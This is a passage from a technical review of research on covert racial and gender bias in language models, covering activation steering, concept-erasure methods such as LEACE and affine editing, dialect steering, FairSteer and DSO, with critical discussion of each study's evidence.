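| Name and original decision | Direction of the push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated, approved | Towards Black | Almost all became denials in middle layers |
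| Black-associated, approved | Towards white | Few changes |
| White-associated, denied | Towards Black | Few changes |
| Black-associated, denied | Towards white | Few changes |

The reversals in the first row occurred in layers 18 to 24 when k was 40. General damage to the model doesn't explain them well, because an equally large push in the opposite direction left most approvals of Black-associated applicants unchanged.

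The same vectors had little effect in later layers, even though the difference was largest there. The researchers therefore took the differences from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The layer 46 vector reversed every approval at k = 10, and they conclude that the late difference carries information relevant to the decision. However, the late vectors are much longer, so a smaller multiple isn't necessarily a smaller change.

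Two other models also approved both groups at similar rates and had a racial difference that grew across layers, but steering affected them differently. In Qwen2.5-14B the asymmetry was reversed. Steering changed decisions most effectively for applicants with Black-associated names, and in later layers than in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B steering did not reliably reverse decisions, and the model often stopped favouring either of the two permitted answers. The asymmetry therefore isn't evidence of a common prejudice against Black applicants in instruction-tuned models.

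### What the reversals show

The size of the push limits what the steering experiment can show. The natural difference at layer 24 was about 1% of a typical activation, so a push of 40 times that difference is about 40% of the activation. Changing a name moves the activation by the natural difference on average, and in the matched pairs this changed very few decisions, almost equally in both directions. The smallest push in the steering experiment was five times the natural difference.

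A vector scaled to 40 times its natural size can have effects that are negligible at its normal strength. For instance, it might overlap slightly with a direction for poor credit. The overlap would hardly matter when a name changes, but multiplying the vector by 40 would multiply the overlap too. The experiment can't distinguish this amplified overlap from a learned association between race and creditworthiness that the model normally suppresses.

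Large edits can also produce activations that no real input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even swapping values between natural activations can do this. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that range, at a distance of 1.41. In the paper's experiments, mean-difference edits, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

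Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can trigger processing that ordinary inputs never trigger. Grant and colleagues argue that a change in behaviour after an edit isn't enough to show how the unedited model works, but they don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

To address such doubts, Tripathy and Buckmann ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis with pairs in which both names were white-associated or both were Black-associated. The resulting vectors were much shorter and much less effective at reversing approvals. The researchers conclude that ordinary variation between names can't account for their results.

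The placebo tests are good evidence that the model represents a systematic difference between the two sets of names, but weaker evidence about what caused the reversals. When both names in each pair come from the same group, the differences between them have no shared direction and mostly cancel out when averaged, so the placebo vector is short. Multiplying it by 40 therefore gives a smaller push than multiplying the racial vector by 40. The paper doesn't report a test with placebo vectors scaled to the racial vector's length, which would show whether the direction mattered or only the size.

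The study shows that amplifying a racial signal can change Gemma's mortgage decisions. This result is not evidence that the model was discriminating under the prompt tested.

### Representations of competence in hiring

A signal's effect under steering may also differ from its role in ordinary decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* derived a direction for expertise, e, from statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". It is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of statement. A person's expertise score is the position of an activation h along that direction, (h · e) / ‖e‖, where ‖e‖ is the length of e.

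The researchers added or subtracted multiples of e while three models assessed Karvonen and Marks's 111 IT résumés. The table shows the share of candidates that each model hired.

| Model | Expertise subtracted | No change | Expertise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Subtracting the expertise direction more than halved Llama's hiring rate. But without steering, the candidates Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired (0.17 against 0.16). So the direction could change Llama's decisions substantially, but it didn't explain which candidates Llama normally chose. In the two Gemma models, hired candidates had higher expertise scores than rejected ones.

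The study also found that when users mentioned their demographic group while asking professional questions, expertise scores varied by group. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly varied with race or gender.

According to the main text, the signals that influence hiring differ between groups even though hiring rates do not. The appendix contradicts this, reporting no significant difference by race or gender in either hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2-2B, the average scores for the four combinations of race and gender ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The study therefore gives no clear evidence of hidden demographic bias in hiring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate gap, because the confidence intervals for Gemma-2-2B's hiring rates extend about 9 points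 in each direction.

### Testing whether ordinary decisions use the signal

To show that a signal affects decisions, an engineer first needs pairs of files that differ only in the name and get different decisions. The engineer then swaps only the suspected signal between the two versions of each file, at its natural strength. If this changes the same decisions as swapping the names does, the signal probably carries most of the names' effect. As a control, swapping a random part of the activation of the same size should change far fewer decisions.

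Nguyen and Tan's interchange test comes close to this. It uses values from real prompts and compares the result with the effect of actually changing the name. Its 85% accuracy is therefore better evidence that Gemma's admissions decisions used the signal than a reversal produced by a push of 40 times the natural difference. It isn't conclusive, because the search looked for a subspace that would give the right answers and could have found one the model doesn't normally use.

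Another test is to remove the signal, which should change ordinary decisions if they depend on it. Ahsan and Wallace found that this can give very different results from amplifying a signal. Strengthening the "Black" feature made the models far more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent. But on more realistic clinical questions, switching off that feature and several others related to race changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. Stating a different race in the same notes did shift that preference significantly in all five tests, so the models were using race, but mostly through parts of their activations that the selected features didn't capture.

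## Erasing the demographic signal

Removing a demographic signal can be a remedy as well as a test. Concept erasure tries to remove the signal by editing activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a person's group from them. Researchers have edited word vectors in this way since 2016, but the main tests on language models' decisions date from 2025.

### From word vectors to LEACE

A word vector represents a word by one fixed list of numbers. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in such vectors and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as job titles. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

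h′ = h − (h · u) u

which has nothing left along u. Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg found that this edit hid the bias without removing it. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it stayed close to other stereotypically female jobs, so a classifier could still pick out the words with a female stereotype.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, repeats the edit. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group, removes the direction it relies on, and trains another classifier on what remains. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes INLP as one of several linear methods that followed the first projections. Its drawback is that every round deletes more of the activation, including parts unrelated to the group.

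*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rounds with a single edit. The method, least-squares concept erasure, uses a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a person's group if and only if every group has the same average activation.

One half of the theorem holds because a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so groups with equal average activations get equal average scores. Under the usual (convex) loss functions, a classifier with the same average score for every group does no better than one that always gives that score. The other half is that if the average activations differ at all, some linear classifier can use the difference to predict the group.

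Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over everyone. W rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part related to the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original activation.

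Suppose two groups of equal size have average activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), and one applicant's activation is (3.4, 0.7). If the two numbers are uncorrelated, LEACE sets the first to its overall average and returns (2, 0.7). If the first number tends to be 0.5 higher when the second is 1 higher, LEACE keeps that relationship. The applicant's second number is 0.3 below average, so LEACE sets the first to 2 − 0.15 and returns (1.85, 0.7).

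Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE on BERT, an older language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. To erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and a classifier could still partly recover them.

### What equal averages leave behind

The same researchers also erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. A linear classifier used the activations to predict each person's profession. Before the edit, the rate at which it correctly identified a profession typically differed between women and men by 19.8 percentage points. Erasure reduced this gap to 8.4 points, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

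But when the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 15.8 points, so about two thirds of the improvement disappeared. A language model with fixed weights can't adapt to an edit this way, but a developer who fine-tunes it later might undo part of the benefit.

Two groups can have equal averages overall but different averages within a profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a two-valued attribute and a two-valued task label are associated, no edit can stop linear classifiers from predicting the attribute both overall and among people with the same label, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task. The experiments used photographs and chest X-rays, but the theorem applies to any embedding. Matched pairs avoid this conflict in the data used to fit an edit, because both groups have identical qualifications.

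LEACE's guarantee also covers only the layer it edits, and later layers can recompute the group from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied it to every layer in turn, refitting each time because editing one layer changes the activations in the next. They tested this on LLaMA and Pythia models, again by erasing part-of-speech information. The prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The models clearly relied on the erased information, since grammar affects almost every word, but the result may not carry over to hiring decisions, which race should not affect at all. Belrose and colleagues called for tests that erase narrower concepts and measure changes in behaviour.

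### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks ran such a test on hiring, but with a different edit. They argue that LEACE is hard to apply to current language models because it needs labelled data for individual tokens, and nobody can say which tokens of a résumé count as "Black" or "white". They used affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose had developed in work on refusals. It moves each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along the demographic direction:

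h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

The number b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. In the example above, u is (1, 0) and b is 2, so the edit turns (3.4, 0.7) into (2, 0.7).

The older projection would set the first number to zero and return (0, 0.7). The groups average 3 and 1 on that number, so zero is below both averages, and later layers may rarely have received such a value in training. This might explain why zeroing can damage a model. In preliminary tests, zeroing worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

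Karvonen and Marks also divided the difference between the groups' averages by each number's standard deviation before choosing the direction to edit, so that noisy numbers counted less. This reduced the damage to Gemma-3, but LEACE's guarantee does not apply to the result. Suppose two groups differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated numbers, whose standard deviations are 1 and 10. After the edit, the groups still differ by about 0.9 on the second number. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation of 10, but a linear classifier with enough data could detect it. Karvonen and Marks were trying to equalize decisions rather than erase the signal completely.

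### Résumé screening in four open models

They computed race and gender directions from 116 short scenarios written by a language model, covering decisions such as hiring and credit. They then edited both directions at every layer and token while four open-weight models screened the 111 real IT résumés. They did not use the résumés or company descriptions to find the directions, so the experiment also tested whether the edit transfers to new text.

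The table shows race gaps in percentage points before and after the edit, averaged over the four anti-discrimination instructions. Positive numbers are gaps in favour of Black candidates. In the middle column, the cue was a college affiliation instead of a name.

| Model | Names, Meta description | Colleges, Meta description | Names, General Motors description and top-10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
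| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 |

Nine of the twelve remaining gaps were below 1 point. The largest average gap left in the study was 2.4 points, for gender in Mistral, down from 6.8.

Averaging over four instructions makes the edit look more reliable than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Mistral's −0.6 in the first column averages four gaps of 0.9 to 3.2 points, two in each direction. With one instruction, the edit moved Gemma-3 12B's college gap from 8.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 4.5 in favour of white ones. With another, its gender gap under the Meta description grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. These figures are noisy, since 4.5 points is a net difference of ten decisions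 out of 222, but an employer will use only one prompt.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to remove, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. With the Meta description, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the full explanation, because closing a gap between two groups should put the new rate between the two old ones. Gemma-3 12B had accepted 48.3% of white and 58.6% of Black candidates, and after the edit it accepted about 67% of both. Because the edit raised acceptance for both groups, an employer using this model would have to reset the acceptance threshold.

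General ability declined less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. MMLU doesn't measure whether the edited models still chose the best candidates, and the résumés had no correct answers to check their choices against.

### Averaging race in two small models

Nguyen and Tan edited the race subspaces that they had found by distributed alignment search in Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Their main method, race averaging, gives every applicant the same values inside the subspace:

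h′ = (I − P) h + P h̄

P h is the part of the activation inside the race subspace, and P h̄ is its average over a batch of applicants of all races. The intervention acts on the last token of the prompt, at one layer. The table shows its effect on BiasScore (lower means less variation with race) and on the overall acceptance rate.

| Model and task | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Change in acceptance (points) |
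|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | +1.1 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | −12.5 |

In Gemma, averaging reduced bias by 57% on admissions and 38% on hiring, but part of the remaining bias ran in the opposite direction. Gemma admitted 62.0% of white and 49.8% of Black applicants before the edit, and 57.5% and 62.8% after it. The reversal was far worse in LLaMA's hiring decisions, where the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 84.5% for white applicants and fell from 83% to 19.8% for Asian applicants.

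Such reversals are possible because averaging equalises only the values inside the subspace. The rest of the activation may still carry information about race, and the two parts may have offset each other before the edit. Later layers can also recover information about race from the name, since the edit leaves the name's tokens unchanged.

Deleting the subspace worked better than averaging for Gemma on the admissions task, where it lowered BiasScore to 2.60. On the hiring task, it made Gemma reject everyone. Deleting a random subspace of the same size made Gemma reject everyone on both tasks, which fits the idea that zeroing a subspace pushes activations outside their normal range.

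Nguyen and Tan then tested whether a subspace learned from Gemma's admissions decisions would reduce bias in other settings. Using it on hiring decisions cut BiasScore by 63%, from 7.28 to 2.67, and raised acceptance by only 4.3 points. When the application appeared as a bulleted list, the score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but only because Gemma now rejected at least 94% of applicants of every race. The list prompt also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1%, so the layout may not be the only cause. When the application stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.32 to 4.83. Averaging the entire activation lowered it almost as much, to 5.05, so the reduction can't be attributed to the race subspace specifically.

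Transfer was also uneven. Erasing a subspace learned from lists reduced bias on applications written as sentences from 10.94 to 6.44, with little change in the acceptance rate. In LLaMA, no transfer produced a useful reduction, and one attempt brought BiasScore to zero only because the model accepted every applicant.

### Removing race features from medical text

Ahsan and Wallace first asked the two Gemma-2 models to write short descriptions of patients with a given condition, and counted how many of 500 described a Black patient. They then switched off the sparse autoencoder feature for Black identity and repeated the task. For comparison, they also tried instructing the models to avoid stereotyped demographics.

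| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing one feature reduced the stereotyping more than the instruction did in all three cases. But these cases involved inventing patients, which is very different from assessing them.

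The more realistic tasks each used 100 to 437 cases. In three, the model read a hospital note and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. In the other two, each model decided whether a patient should receive pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace stated the patient's race as Black or white in otherwise identical text and compared how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". Because the text stated the patient's race, the results are only indirect evidence about covert bias.

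The largest difference, for fibroids, was 0.51 in log-odds, enough to raise a patient's chance of a "yes" from 50% to about 62%. Switching off seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one reduced the difference by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. It had no effect on the other three tasks. Removing race features from five layers at once did not help either.

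Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better here, significantly reducing the difference in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

### Why the edits transferred so differently

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan | Ahsan and Wallace |
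|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 12 to 27 billion | 2 and 3 billion | 2 and 9 billion |
| Place of the edit | All layers and tokens | One layer, last token | One middle layer, then five |
| Source of the signal | Group averages over varied scenarios | Search on one prompt format | Autoencoder features |
| Type of edit | Move to midpoint | Replace with average | Set to zero |

Erasing the signal at every layer and token probably helps, because it makes the group harder to recover in later layers. But it can't be enough, since Ahsan and Wallace gained nothing from editing more layers. They suggest that race is concentrated in a few features when a model generates a fictional patient, but spread out and mixed with medical concepts when it processes a long note.

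How the researchers found the signal may matter more. Averaging over 116 varied scenarios tends to cancel whatever is specific to any one of them and keep what they share. A search on a single prompt format, with 500 dimensions to choose from, can include features that predict Gemma's decisions only in that format.

Model size is a weaker explanation on the current evidence, although larger models may represent race more consistently across texts. Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B are close in size but gave very different results, which Nguyen and Tan attribute to LLaMA's weaker representation of race. Applying Karvonen and Marks's edit to Gemma 2B, on the prompts where the race subspace failed to transfer, would help separate these explanations.

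### What the edits were competing against

An edit to the activations has to work better than simpler remedies. The simplest is to give the model an instruction, but results vary widely. Instructions helped on four of Ahsan and Wallace's clinical tasks, while several of the instructions Nguyen and Tan tested made bias worse or led the model to accept or reject everyone. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models screened Japanese-format résumés and favoured women, and an instruction to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any of them.

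Deleting the names removed nearly all of that bias. When a name is the only cue, an employer can therefore get most of the benefit of erasure without changing the model. Internal edits are more useful for cues that can't be deleted, such as a college or a way of writing. Karvonen and Marks's college test is the best evidence that internal edits work on such cues. None of the three main experiments tested dialect.

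The comparison with output-level training is less complete. Karvonen and Marks used four models that had already gone through their developers' post-training, and they kept the anti-discrimination instructions in the prompt during the edit. Their experiment shows that an internal edit can remove bias that remains after ordinary post-training and an instruction. They didn't compare the edit with new preference training on matched hiring decisions, which might also have closed the gap. They acknowledge that targeted training could eventually reduce some of these biases.

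### Nonlinear erasure

LEACE blocks only linear classifiers. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 for group A, but −1 or +1 equally often for group B. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. A classifier that ignores the minus sign can still separate them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so in principle they could do the same.

Akbari and colleagues tested how much information earlier erasure methods, including nonlinear ones, leave behind. They applied the methods to gender in biographies and to race, as signalled by dialect, in tweets. After the best of these methods, a nonlinear classifier could still predict the attribute from BERT's activations 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance.

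Their own method, Obliviator, trains a network to transform the activations in small steps. At each step it reduces a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which with suitable settings is zero only when two variables are fully independent. In simplified form, the network minimises

HSIC(z, group) − HSIC(z, task)

where z is the transformed activation. The first term removes information about the group, and the second preserves information about the task, such as a person's profession. Obliviator brought the nonlinear classifiers close to chance, but usually at some cost to accuracy on the task. The cost was smaller for activations from more capable models, and larger when the data used for erasure contained an artificial link between race and the task. When a separate classifier judged the sentiment of the tweets, erasure also made its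 predictions more equal between the dialects.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, preserve more information than Obliviator with a different design. An encoder compresses each activation into z, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from z and the person's group. Because the decoder receives the group separately, z does not need to contain it, and an HSIC term penalizes any remaining dependence between the two. On BERT's representations of biographies, with gender prediction reduced to about chance, a classifier still identified 74% of professions correctly, compared with 61% at best for Obliviator.

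They prove that erasure is complete if the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly, z is independent of the group, and everything worth keeping is unrelated to the group. Real training meets these conditions only approximately, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a given trained encoder has removed all of the demographic signal. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. An activation could in principle encode an attribute in a form as hard to read as an encrypted message.

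Neither 2026 study tested whether erasure changes a language model's own decisions about people. Karvonen and Marks used a linear edit to close most of the hiring gaps they measured, so full nonlinear erasure may not be necessary for hiring. Full erasure would also be harder to add to a model, because z is a new representation that the model's later layers can't use. Simai and colleagues' decoder can turn z back into an ordinary activation, but only after someone specifies a group. The method then steers every applicant's representation towards that group instead of erasing the group information.

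## Steering activations, with or without a probe as trigger

Activation steering shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction while the model runs. Erasure removes a demographic signal from the activations, whereas steering can weaken the signal, strengthen it or move the model towards a different kind of answer. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so an engineer can adjust its strength between requests or switch it off.

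### Adding a fixed vector

The simplest version adds the same vector to every input:

h′ = h + c × u

The steering vector u is usually the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, and the number c sets the strength. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) reports that researchers often try every layer, keep the one where steering works best, and add the vector there at every token. The choice of layer matters a great deal. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, steering that reversed most approvals when applied in Gemma's middle layers had little effect in its later ones.

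A fixed vector has a basic weakness as a remedy for covert bias. Both sides of a matched pair receive the same push, so the difference between them doesn't change:

(h_A + c × u) − (h_B + c × u) = h_A − h_B

Suppose two groups average 3 and 1 along the demographic direction. Subtracting 1 from everyone's value gives averages of 2 and 0, which are still 2 apart. This shift can change the decision gap, because the later layers are nonlinear and a decision has a threshold. The gap disappears if the shift makes the model approve everyone, but the model still receives the same information about the group. To make the averages equal, the engineer would have to shift the groups differently, for example by subtracting 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second.

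### Steering the dialect of a continuation

Fixed steering is better suited to a model that is biased in the same direction on every input. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) describes such a case. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American English, had Gemini translate them into Standard American English, and split each version into an opening and an ending. They asked six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters which ending better continued an opening. Without steering, the models chose the African American English ending for an African American English opening only 30% to 44% of the time.

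The steering vector was the average difference between the two dialects' activations over 7,000 pairs. To choose the layers, the researchers added noise to the words that carried dialect features, such as "finna". They restored the original activation at one layer and token at a time, and measured how much this brought back the preference for the matching ending. They steered the four layers with the largest effects, each in proportion to its effect.

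The table shows how often each model chose the African American English ending after an African American English opening. The few-shot prompt contained four worked examples. Context-aware decoding gives the opening more influence over what the model writes next, and LoRA trained the models on endings that matched the opening's dialect.

| Model | No change | Few-shot prompt | Context-aware decoding | LoRA | Steering |
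|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6% | 42.5% | 39.4% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3% | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 42.9% | 48.4% | 46.2% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 47.2% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering did best in every model and changed the models' choices after Standard American English openings by less than 3 points. Three African American English speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of comparisons and the unsteered one in 9.8%.

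Steering too strongly can reduce a model's performance on Standard American English. At the highest strength, Phi-4 chose the matching ending for 70% of African American English openings, but its score on Standard American English openings fell from 89% to 68%. Its perplexity on standard text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text, rose from 26.5 to 45.2. Phi-3 deteriorated similarly, while the other four models tolerated the same strength. Engineers therefore have to tune the strength for each model and test it on inputs that steering was not meant to affect.

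The push seems too small to have changed Gemma-3-27B's answers so much, unless the code rescales the vectors in a way the paper doesn't describe. Each layer's vector has length 1, the four weights add up to 1, and the strength never exceeds 1. In Gemma-3-12B, Tripathy and Buckmann measured an average activation difference between racial groups with a length of about 1,200, and even that was only about 1% of the length of a typical activation.

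Choosing layers carefully helped but wasn't essential. Steering four random layers still achieved 30% to 70% of the reduction in the models' preference for standard endings, as measured by probabilities.

LoRA and steering had the same goal, so a poor target for output-level training doesn't fully explain the result. Steering's advantage was large on the multiple-choice questions but small elsewhere. In Llama, LoRA lowered perplexity on African American English endings from 67.7 to 64.9, and steering to 64.1. The LoRA models were trained to continue text rather than answer questions about it, which may explain part of their lower multiple-choice scores.

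Those scores also depend on where the researchers cut the tweets. Cutting them at the midpoint raised the unsteered Phi-4's score from 40% to 60%, about as much as steering did. The researchers tested all the methods on the same questions, so this doesn't undermine the ranking, but it makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

More importantly, the study measures which dialect a model continues in, not what it decides about speakers. A model that continues a tweet in African American English might still match its writer with a lower-status job. The test closest to a decision asked models to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Phi-4 gave both versions of a tweet the same label in 74% of cases without steering, 78% after LoRA and 86% with steering. That is encouraging, but agreement would also rise if steering made the model use one label more often.

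### Matching the push to the input

Cyberey and colleagues avoid the weakness of a fixed vector by scaling the push to each activation:

h′ = h + λ × (h · u) u

Here u has length 1, so (h · u) u is the part of the activation h that lies along u. Setting λ to −1 removes that part, as the early projection methods did for word vectors. A value between −1 and 0 weakens it, and a positive value strengthens it.

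They tested this on eight models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters, asking each model to state the gender indicated by a sentence. The bias score was the typical difference between the probabilities of "female" and "male" answers. Removing the gender component lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral NeMo 12B, but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo 2 7B. The way they computed the vector also mattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary difference of means lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.60, while a version that weighted each prompt by the model's own answer lowered it to 0.32.

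Many of the test sentences stated the person's gender, so naming it was the correct answer. A lower score could therefore reflect worse reading comprehension in the edited model rather than less bias. The published version, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), reports that the method also generalises to racial bias.

### FairSteer and its trigger

Another way to adapt steering to the input is to steer only when a probe detects a problem. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of a prompt, using data mainly from BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite a stereotyped answer. Activations were labeled biased if they led to a stereotyped answer and unbiased if they led to a correct one. The probe was most accurate between layers 13 and 15.

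The steering vector v came from 110 BBQ questions. Li and colleagues ran each question with a stereotyped answer attached, such as "the 58-year-old", and again with "not enough information". They averaged the differences, so that v ran from the biased activations to the unbiased ones. When the model is in use, the rule is

h′ = h + v if P(unbiased | h) < 0.5, and h′ = h otherwise

The table compares this rule with adding the vector to every question. Each cell gives BBQ accuracy, then the bias score on ambiguous questions, where zero means no bias.

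| Model | No steering | Vector always added | Vector added when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2%, 2.4 | 39.3%, 0.9 | 46.3%, 1.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6%, 5.9 | 52.8%, 0.1 | 74.0%, −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0%, 13.6 | 62.2%, 0.7 | 90.2%, 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2%, 10.3 | 59.8%, 2.3 | 73.4%, 3.8 |

Both versions reduced bias, but accuracy was much higher with the trigger. Without it, the vector pushes every activation towards "not enough information", which probably spoils some answers to the BBQ questions that do contain enough information. The trigger also limited the loss of accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to at most 0.4 points in any of the six models.

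The BBQ results probably overstate how well FairSteer would work on new questions, because Li and colleagues trained the probe on most of the questions they used for testing. When they trained a probe on a single BBQ category, such as age, its accuracy was above 90% on that category but below 80% on the others. The steering vectors for different categories were almost parallel, so the poor transfer seems to come from the probe.

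On UNQOVER, a separate set of questions that don't give enough information to answer, FairSteer raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 20.8% to 58.0%. Adding a debiasing prompt instead raised it to 99.8%, and also beat FairSteer in three of the other five models. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, with a score of 50 meaning no preference. FairSteer lowered scores of about 70 on this test by 0.4 to 1.5 points. On open-ended text, GPT-4's ratings of stereotyping fell from 20.3 to 14.2 out of 100 for Vicuna 13B, but only from 19.4 to 19.2 for Llama 3 8B.

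None of these benchmarks measures decisions on matched pairs, and it isn't obvious how to build a trigger for such decisions. A stereotyped answer on BBQ can be recognised by itself, but a rejected résumé looks the same whether the name or the experience led the model to reject it, so a single résumé can't be labelled for training the probe. An engineer could run each training résumé under two names and label those where the decision changed, but a model with only a small gap between names would provide few examples.

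A probe could instead detect the applicant's group and trigger a different correction for each group, but this causes a problem near the probe's threshold. Suppose the groups again average 3 and 1, and the rule subtracts 1 from everyone above 2 and adds 1 to everyone below. An applicant at 2.1 moves to 1.1 and one at 1.9 moves to 2.9, so two nearly identical activations end up far apart and in the opposite order. Karvonen and Marks's edit needs no trigger because it moves every applicant to the midpoint, which is 2 here.

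### Learning the intervention from decisions

The methods so far choose a vector from activations and then check what it does to the output. Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), which Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, developed to reduce occupational stereotyping, learns the edit from the model's decisions:

h′ = h + λ × (a ⊙ h + b)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vectors a and b determine how much to rescale and shift each number in the activation. Training sets their values with λ at 1, and the user can later choose a smaller λ for a weaker effect.

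The researchers trained the edit by reinforcement learning on 600 examples, each a pair of images of a man and a woman in the same occupation. A choice that follows the model's usual pattern for that occupation gets a reward of −1, and the opposite choice gets +1. If a model picks the man in 80% of doctor pairs, the average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. This matches the 60-percentage-point gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped choices, so maximising the reward is the same as closing the gap.

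In the hiring test, five models that process images and text saw such a pair and had to say whom to hire for the occupation. The prompt didn't mention gender, so any bias in the answers counts as covert, with appearance as the cue. The table shows the average size of the gap across occupations, in percentage points.

| Model | No edit | Debiasing prompt | Fixed vector | DSO, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
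| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.2 | 31.9 | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.9 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 28.8 | 31.8 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 65.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 19.7 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 9.0 |

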